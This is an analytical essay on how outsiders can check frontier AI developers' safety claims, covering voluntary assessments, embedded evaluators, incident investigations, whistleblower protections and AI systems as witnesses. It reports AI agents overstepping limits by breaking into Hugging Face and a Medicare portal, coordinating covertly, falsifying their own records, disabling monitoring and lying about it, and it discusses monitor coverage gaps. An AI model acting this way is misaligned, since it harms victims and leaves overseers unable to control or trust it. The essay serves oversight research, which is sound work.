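No law required the four companies to take part, and xAI, Amazon and the leading Chinese developers were not among them. Companies that expect to look good have more reason to volunteer, so a voluntary assessment will probably make the industry look safer than it is. But a careful company might stay out to protect its secrets, which would make the industry look less safe.

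To see how large the first effect could be, suppose six developers have yearly disaster risks of 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5% and 8%, and only the four safest volunteer. If the risks are independent, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is about 6% among the volunteers and about 18% among all six, so even a perfect assessment of the volunteers would miss about two-thirds of the total risk.

Requiring every company's approval creates a different gap, because each company can block evidence that makes it look worse than the others. A company that is ahead may also refuse, to avoid provoking its rivals. If each of four companies would independently approve a particular comparison 70% of the time, all four would approve it only 24% of the time. The public report is therefore likely to cover mostly what the companies have in common, rather than the differences an outsider needs to know about to monitor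 the race.

Readers can partly correct for this if they know where evidence is missing. When METR assessed acceleration at Anthropic in the autumn, it kept the right to disclose that the company had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on the redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such disclosures help readers decide how much to trust a conclusion, but they can't replace the missing evidence. A company can also stop cooperating on a topic, as Anthropic did when it dropped the part of METR's work on how the company divided compute between safety and capabilities.

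### Who else could combine the reports?

METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to combine company assessments into public, industry-wide ones, and METR's Frontier Risk Report was a first step. By August 2026 METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates* page, so money may not be the main obstacle. The larger problem is that METR can't compel a company to take part. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

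The EU's AI Office has a better legal position. It receives similar documents from several frontier developers, can demand more, and works for an institution that can fine developers that refuse. Its main weakness is that many of its powers depend on a company putting a model on the European market. A developer could use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a race between states could involve models that no company ever sells.

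California's Office of Emergency Services receives information about internal use earlier. From 2027 it must publish an annual anonymised report on serious incidents, but SB 53 doesn't require it to combine the companies' internal risk summaries in the same way. New York's new office could do something similar once the state's law takes effect. Neither state can order a foreign government to disclose anything, and both would struggle to collect information from developers that do no business in the state.

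A federal office could have wider powers. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Office of Financial Research to study risks that supervisors could miss by looking at banks one at a time, and gave it the power to subpoena data. An equivalent office for AI could collect all six items from every large developer in the same format and on the same dates. It could also ask whether a competitor's actions had influenced any decision to weaken a safety measure. Companies might answer evasively, but penalties for false answers would make lying riskier than leaving the subject out of a voluntary report.

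The office would then have to decide what to publish. Industry totals can reveal a company's secrets when there are only a few companies. If the published total for two developers is 100 units of compute, the one with 60 can work out that its rival has 40. With five developers, each would learn only the combined amount held by the other four, but that might still show a leader that its lead was shrinking. A safer choice would be to publish whether safety effort across the industry was rising or falling, and give the individual figures only to officials who could act on them.

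## Can evaluators working inside a company confirm what it reports?

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. In autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI started programmes under that name, though OpenAI's gives evaluators less access than this definition implies. Evaluators' ability to confirm what a company reports depends on which records it opens to them, and any limits on what they may publish also limit what everyone else learns.

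### What can each level of access settle?

Readers can compare the old and new versions of a company's public safety policy to see whether the company has weakened a promise. But public documents alone can't show whether the company did what it wrote, so they can't confirm a claim such as "our monitors cover all internal use of our models."

Testing a finished model can confirm that it has an ability. If testers get it to break into a simulated company network, it can do so, regardless of what its developer reported. It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability, because better testers might have succeeded. OpenAI has supported outside tests of its models before release since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 the testers examined hacking, laboratory planning and evasion of oversight, among other skills.

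Apollo Research, which studies scheming (AI models covertly working against their developers), argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests just before release are not enough. It gives three reasons: a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, and models may notice when someone is testing them. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while they were still in development, so a test of the final version would have come too late to catch the problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, evaluators sorted their evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Testing a finished model gives good evidence of means, but opportunity depends on safeguards that only the company can show.

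An evaluator who reads the private version of a risk report can determine whether the public version fairly reflects what the company believes. That mattered in August 2026, when Anthropic privately thought it plausible that AI had doubled the company's pace of progress but publicly wrote that it had not. However, the private version is still the company's own account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on the private report alone. The reviewers could judge the report's argument, but not whether Anthropic had left out an awkward test result.

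Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. Still, a company's power to veto reviews makes the published ones harder to interpret, because readers never see those it blocks. If four reviews in ten were critical and the company blocked three of the four, readers would see six favourable reviews and one critical one.

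Evaluators with employee-like access during development can confirm or refute claims about what a company does. METR reported in October 2026 that two researchers had spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents. They found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began, a gap that nobody could have found by testing a finished model. But a company often hurries because it believes its rivals are less careful, and an evaluator inside that company can't determine whether this is true.

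### What can a careful reader find?

An evaluator can find weaknesses in a company's risk report mostly by reading, as METR did in a review published in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

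One reason was that the staff survey had too few respondents. Suppose 20 randomly chosen employees are asked whether the model could replace a researcher, and none says yes. If 14% of all staff would have said yes, this would still happen about one time in twenty, so a unanimous "no" doesn't rule out a sizeable minority who disagree. Each answer in a sample of that size changes the result by five percentage points, so it matters that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also cited its earlier research on how badly people judge such questions.

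METR also found that the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could contribute to a catastrophe by greatly speeding up research, even before it could do all of it. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, along with other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. If it had relied only on what Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed. This is a serious criticism because a company that reaches the right answer through a weak argument may use the same argument for its next, more capable model.

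The review had some effect. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published an updated review alongside the original. METR recommends reading the original review because it describes the report as METR first received it. METR had seen some non-public material, so an ordinary reader could not have reviewed the report quite as well. But even a closer reading of the report would not have shown how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers. METR needed internal data for that, and got it for its autumn assessment of acceleration, although Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence.

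### What did Anthropic and OpenAI agree to?

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as Anthropic does. It also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms for METR.

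OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes other terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Gyges (2026) describes METR's policy on payment in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

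| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff | Six from Apollo; Goodfire's interpretability researchers; METR; Transluce staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Systems | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Apollo: selected models, training data and monitoring systems. Goodfire: model internals. METR: the largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce: a handful of models and selected alignment tests |
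| Duration | "Ongoing" in the September pledge | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Payment | No cash, but METR accepts free use of models | METR: no cash. Transluce: none, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Redaction | Anthropic can redact within preset categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information from Apollo and Transluce |
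| Right to publish | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo: two reports. Goodfire: findings as work proceeds. Transluce: one report, with no results on internal-only models |

Transluce will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish the results (last cell of the table). This is a serious restriction, because outsiders would learn the most about the race from those models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will see them. Transluce can also ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI will decide whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

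Under an unusual rule, Apollo may publish what OpenAI staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If an engineer said that a manager had switched off a monitor for a weekend, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or other evidence, perhaps the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over information that evaluators can get only by talking to people.

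Apollo's terms do not let OpenAI redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce can report whether OpenAI's restrictions affected its own. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible when a finding shows how to get past a safeguard, but a long one would leave outsiders judging a race from old evidence.

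### Does OpenAI's programme meet Altman's pledge?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same. Two months later, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that AI safety researchers, including some who used to work at OpenAI, thought OpenAI's new safety programme fell far short of that promise.

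OpenAI says assessors get "access to some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. These include source code, training data, unfinished models, monitoring systems, and discussions with the engineers responsible. OpenAI calls this a first phase and presents it as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Altman said on the day of the announcement that outside opinions on safety would become "increasingly important and valuable".

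Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord, but not the September pledge, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention. He suspects that OpenAI is backing away from the pledge, but he welcomes the programme as credible work that the company allowed voluntarily.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet given evaluators employee-like access. Transluce, which has reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo also describes its access as scoped. It is less clear whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment and deeper access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. If that assessment still covers only selected tests and a few models, it will be hard to believe that the pilot was a step towards what Altman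 promised.

### Testing one claim from start to finish

Evaluators with plenty of access still need to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries and proposes that evaluators organize their work around the developer's own safety claims. The developer states a claim, and the evaluator specifies what would show it to be false, gathers evidence, and publishes a verdict.

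In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the claims concern subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
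3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect reasoning about it.

In a hypothetical example of the third claim, with invented figures, a developer states that none of its models attempted subversion during internal use in October, when staff ran 10 million agent sessions. The evaluator first makes the claim precise. Switching off a monitor counts as subversion if the agent does it on its own initiative and hides it, but not if an authorised engineer asked for it. One confirmed case would falsify the claim. The developer and the evaluator also agree that the evaluator will give no verdict on unrecorded sessions.

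The evaluator then compares computing records with the monitoring logs and finds that the monitor covered only 9.5 million sessions. The evaluator stages 200 attempts at subversion, and the monitor catches 180, or 90%. The evaluator also finds that all 1,000 real sessions the monitor flagged in October were false alarms. Finally, the evaluator reads 30,000 randomly chosen sessions from the rest and finds no subversion.

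The random sample could easily miss rare subversion. If one session in 10,000 involved subversion, the monitored sessions would include about 950 cases, but a sample of 30,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The staged attempts are stronger evidence. If the monitor catches 90% of real attempts, each independently of the others, it would miss a single attempt 10% of the time and both of two attempts 1% of the time. So there were probably no more than one or two attempts, provided that real attempts resemble the staged ones. A model that understood the monitor might be much better at avoiding it, so the third claim depends partly on the fourth.

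The published verdict would be that the evaluator found no evidence against the claim in 9.5 million sessions, could not assess the other 500,000, and had little confidence about subtler attempts. This is narrower than the developer's "none" but far more useful to a reader. The developer could extend its monitoring and make a stronger claim the next month.

This procedure would also work for claims about competition. A developer might state that a rival's launch had not shortened its safety testing. An evaluator could check calendars and internal messages for evidence that would disprove this, such as managers cutting the testing schedule the day after the launch and giving the launch as their reason. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards rather than competition.

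### Are the evaluators as independent as auditors?

Financial auditing is a natural comparison, since companies have long let outsiders check their accounts, but companies pay their own auditors, which is a known weakness. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from it. Transluce and METR avoid this problem by refusing payment. Gyges, a fierce critic of METR, replies that METR accepts millions of dollars' worth of free access to AI models. Gyges also says METR received $10 million through a programme at the research organisation RAND funded by Coefficient Giving, whose major backers include investors in Anthropic. That link is indirect, and METR's $71 million in recent commitments makes it less dependent on any one grant of this size.

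Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but readers should not treat it as an independent audit.

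At an American listed company, a committee of directors, who must be independent of management, chooses the auditor. AI developers choose their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

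A listed company that dismisses its auditor must disclose this and find another, because it needs audited accounts every year. Anthropic could legally end METR's access and carry on developing models, though METR could embarrass it by publicising the dismissal. Anthropic can also avoid an unwelcome question without ending METR's access, as it showed when it dropped METR's work on how the company divides its compute.

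The penalties differ even more. An American executive who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years. California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the only penalty is a fine, and a court might not apply the rule to something an engineer told an evaluator in a meeting. Anthropic has compared its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is accurate about where the evaluators work, but bank examiners have government authority.

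Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because it has only about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands. But METR found and published mistakes in May and again in November, so this conclusion is too harsh unless a check must be able to stop the company. In both reviews METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, and nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator tells a company that the risk is high.

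### Is access enough?

Companies have promised to let evaluators see their operations, but that doesn't guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states this main objection in its title. One reason is that evaluators may have time to read only a small share of agent sessions. As a rough calculation, six people working full time for four months have about 4,000 hours. If they did nothing but read sessions at five minutes each, they would finish about 49,000, or half a percent of 10 million. They could have AI read the rest, but then their verdict would depend on how well that AI spots problems.

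Irene Solaiman, policy chief of Hugging Face, gave other reasons in remarks that EconoTimes reported. Evaluators need expertise in the particular systems they assess, and inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Repeating a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The software around a model also affects its performance, so a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one. These problems are especially serious for anyone judging a race, because that requires comparable results from several companies.

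Cotra makes the more basic objection that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies seldom make standardised safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. For instance, a company may report good scores on alignment tests when its training has only taught the model to do well on those tests. Apollo's procedure answers part of this objection by making the developer state a claim precisely enough to test, but it can't provide a reliable test if none exists.

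The evaluators argue for starting without a law because the need is urgent and someone has to learn how to do the work. Apollo Research calls embedding "a good first step", but warns that it may not achieve much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Cotra's doubt strengthens the case for starting without a law, because a legislature that wrote detailed rules now might require tests that turn out to measure the wrong thing, whereas a six-week pilot is easy to change.

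The case for leaving embedded evaluation voluntary is weaker. A developer that admits strict evaluators accepts delays and embarrassment that its rivals can avoid, so competition gives each developer a reason to offer a little less access than it promised. A law could remove the rivals' advantage by requiring the same access from every large developer. The current terms, which the companies under inspection helped write, may also become the model for later rules simply because they came first. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would fund them and how they would stay independent.

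## How can incident reports and insider warnings be checked?

Embedded evaluators see only the companies that let them in, and only what their agreements cover. Outsiders also learn about dangers from what companies disclose after an incident, from employees, and increasingly from AI systems that developers use to monitor other AI systems. Any of these sources can provide information that nobody else has, but can also be wrong, by accident or on purpose.

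After an incident, the company has most of the evidence, but it also has the most to lose. It may fear lawsuits, lost customers or a delayed release, or that details would help rivals or hackers. Its first account may also contain honest mistakes, because its engineers write it while they are still working out what happened. The best check is a record that the company doesn't control, such as the victim's server logs. Without one, outsiders need the company's raw records and some way to tell whether anything is missing.

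### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. In response, METR proposed that companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July, OpenAI voluntarily agreed to an outside investigation of the attack. METR took no payment, though the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

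In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) answer seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI. Six cover which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, is whether the hacking test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The test did encourage it to some extent. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, and they carried on.

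The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their view of the incident changed a lot between the first and the last. They started with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and soon had about 285. They also had a copy of an unauthorised message board that the agents had used to communicate. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 15 messages about the attack and looked in the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

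OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search rather than by how important they looked. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set. They discovered only on this third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. A report written after the first visit would have omitted this, although nothing suggests that OpenAI was hiding it.

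The final report found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed that one or two agents were responsible. One detail also has support from outside OpenAI, because Hugging Face says it cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, when the transcripts show the agents losing it.

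Some gaps remain. One of the 100 sampled messages was untraceable, so the true share could plausibly be as high as 5%. The test also can't detect agents that attacked without writing on the message board. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign otherwise. OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information from the investigators' report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

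The agreed scope matters more than these gaps for studying competition. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's own investigation. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI had weak safeguards because it was rushing to keep up with a rival.

OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on the same day. It says that OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that account beforehand and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything. A month later, METR's president told senators about the incident in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate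 on AI agent incidents* (2026). METR led the investigation, so his testimony doesn't count as a second confirmation.

Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. An investigator with the legal power to demand records would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

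### How late can a report be?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

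The government learned of the breach at least nine weeks after it happened. To judge OpenAI's conduct, an outsider would also need to know when the company discovered it. If OpenAI knew in June, it was dishonest to stay silent all summer. If it found the breach in late August while searching old logs, it reported fairly quickly, but its monitoring had failed to detect one of its own agents breaking into a government system. Dated internal messages and records of log searches could show when OpenAI found out.

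Most reporting deadlines also start when the company discovers or confirms the incident:

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| The EU's code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning that its model was involved |
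| | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident gives companies a reason not to look for incidents.

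None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A breach with minor effects probably falls outside the definition. The EU's code fits better because it covers cyberattacks, but those reports go to the EU's AI Office. Australia's data-breach law makes the organisation that holds the data responsible for notification, but that organisation can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

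A similar delay came to light in September. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki in May and used it as a message board, at one point posing as its administrator. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack much faster, within about two weeks of its end, perhaps because Hugging Face had noticed the intruders and could have gone public itself.

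If so, outsiders hear soonest about incidents that a victim notices, and may never hear about those that stay inside a company. A rise in reported incidents could mean that agents are misbehaving more, or just that more victims are noticing. SB 53 helps a little by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the state can compare the date a victim gives for an incident with the date the developer gives.

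### Warnings from employees

An employee may know that a manager cut a test short, or why. But employees see only part of a company, and those who resign over safety are likely to be more worried than those who stay. Some employees have a grievance, and others own shares. Because owning shares gives staff a reason to keep quiet, their silence is weak evidence that there are no safety problems.

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned that AI threatened humanity. According to ABC News, industry leaders called for a slowdown after this resignation. One of them was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the company and the researcher seem to have agreed that AI was advancing too fast. They may have disagreed about whether Anthropic should keep building it in the meantime.

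Giving up a well-paid job to issue a warning suggests that a researcher is sincere, but the warning could still be wrong. Outsiders can check any specific claim behind a forecast about humanity, even though they can't check the forecast itself against company records. For example, if the researcher says that the company overruled its safety staff on a particular date, a colleague who was there could confirm it.

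OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to judge a dispute from outside. The company confirmed the departures on 1 October. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said its investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that an outside AI safety organisation received the information.

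The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that they followed the company's working norms, under which it encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations, and they deny being the source of a leak to the press. They argue that abrupt dismissals will make colleagues afraid to speak, and that staff can no longer tell which conduct is acceptable. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

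OpenAI defended its firing of AI safety researchers in an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the company called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust" and rejected the suggestion that safety staff would now fear raising concerns.

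Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken a written rule that managers had long ignored. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in deciding who sees its secrets, and an evaluator can't do its job if nobody will talk to it. To settle the matter, someone independent would need to compare what the researchers sent with the rules in force that day and with how managers had treated similar sharing before. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies the letter addresses, could commission that comparison and publish the result without revealing the secrets.

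The dispute also matters for METR's investigation because Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and Balesni had worked on the case too. The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and praised them for being forthcoming. If such staff now fear for their jobs, the next investigators may get worse explanations from them, even with the same documents.

### What do whistleblower laws protect?

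SB 53 bars a frontier developer from punishing certain employees for reporting danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. This protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

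If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. This protection is strong, but it doesn't cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators. An engineer could safely take a concern to the attorney general, who may be unable to test it, but this part of SB 53 wouldn't protect them if they took it to METR, which might be able to.

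SB 53 can protect someone who warns about competitive pressure even if nobody has broken the law. Suppose a safety engineer reports that managers cut testing from 40 days to 25 after a rival's launch, and has good reason to think that this leaves a dangerous weapons-related ability undetected. SB 53 should apply, because the report describes a specific danger arising from the developer's own activities. But suppose the engineer instead reports that all five leading developers are cutting their tests a little, and that these cuts are tolerable individually but not together. Because this risk is collective, a court might well decide that no single developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger, so the engineer might not be protected.

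Other laws don't close this gap. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, and under some conditions it protects people who go to the press. But it too applies to breaches of rules, including conduct that defeats the rules' purpose. Legislators could add good-faith warnings about collective risk to the reports the law protects, and name an official to receive such warnings from several companies.

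### When the witness is an AI system

On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI could tell the denial was false only because it had other evidence of what the agent had done.

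A model can make a false statement without intending to deceive. Models write text that fits the conversation, and an answer about past conduct may not draw on any record of it. In the Hugging Face case, a technical reset erased part of one agent's history, and the agent later came across its own messages with no record of sending them. An honest denial that it had sent them would have been false. Training can also reward a model for appearing to succeed, which makes it more likely to describe its work favourably.

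Models are no more dependable when they report on each other. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. The copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

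AI systems can also stay silent when something is wrong. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none that did so. Investigators should treat a model's report as a lead to follow up, but they need evidence from another source before they believe it.

**Protected logs** are records that the AI system can't alter, usually because a separate machine keeps them. In the Hugging Face case, agents edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded separately. However, at least 96 transcripts contained actions that agents had faked during recording, so the protected copies included false entries. The fakes that investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones.

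Logs also need protection from being altered by the developer that keeps them. Each day, the developer can give an outsider a hash of the log, which is a short digital fingerprint computed from the file. If the developer later edits the log, its hash will no longer match the outsider's copy. A match proves only that the log hasn't changed since that day, not that it was accurate or complete.

**Questioning separate copies** of a model can expose invented details, because copies that make something up may invent different things. Suppose each copy answers wrongly 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, three copies would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time. But the copies have the same training, so they may share a blind spot. If it causes half of each copy's errors, all three will be wrong about 10% of the time, and asking a hundred more copies would barely help. When a second copy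 of GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the malicious act, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated how concerning the act was. A different developer's model might have a different blind spot. Investigators also have to make sure that the copies can't communicate. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in its hacking test, but 1,200 of them found a way to communicate.

**Physical evidence** includes a computing site's electricity use, traffic through its network cables, and changes to a victim's machines. An AI system that can rewrite logs can't change the record of a site's electricity use if the meter is out of its reach. If an agent reports that it stopped work at midnight but power use stays high until six, investigators should find out why. Another job on the same chips could be the reason, but meter readings don't show which job used the power. A quiet theft of data might not show up in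 power use.

### Grading a report

A reader can judge reports from companies, employees and AI systems by the same procedure.

1. Reduce the report to one claim with a date, so that someone could show it to be false.
2. Note who made it, whether they saw the events themselves, and what they stand to gain. A claim that embarrasses its source deserves more trust. Reports that trace back to the same source count once.
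3. Look for a record that the source could not have altered.
4. Write down what would refute the claim, and find out whether anyone has looked for it.

A claim is strong if an independent record supports it and a serious search for contrary evidence has failed. It is moderate if only one of these is true, and a lead if neither is. Applied to the cases above, the procedure gives these results:

| Claim | Made by | Independent record | What would refute it | Grade |
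|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Outside investigators using OpenAI's data | Hugging Face's account agrees on the end date, but doesn't confirm the number | Server logs showing far fewer attackers | Moderate |
| Three researchers broke OpenAI's rules | OpenAI | None public | Proof that managers had approved the sharing | Lead |
| The dismissals have made staff afraid to speak | The dismissed researchers | None public | A confidential survey showing no change | Lead |
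| The agent did not weaken monitoring | The agent | OpenAI's evidence contradicts it | Evidence of the change | Refuted |

The first claim is graded only moderate because the number of attackers comes from OpenAI's data, although the investigators tested that data for gaps. Hugging Face could raise the grade by letting the investigators compare its server logs with the transcripts.

A warning that competition is making AI dangerous is too broad to grade as a whole, so reviewers need to divide it into smaller claims and grade each one separately. For example, an employee may know that their own company cut its testing after a rival's launch, but can usually only guess whether rivals did the same.

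## Can states find each other's large AI computing sites?

A government worried about a rival state's AI project will rarely have an evaluator or a friendly employee inside the project. It can still look for the project's computing sites, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which need electricity, cooling and a building.

### Why start with chips?

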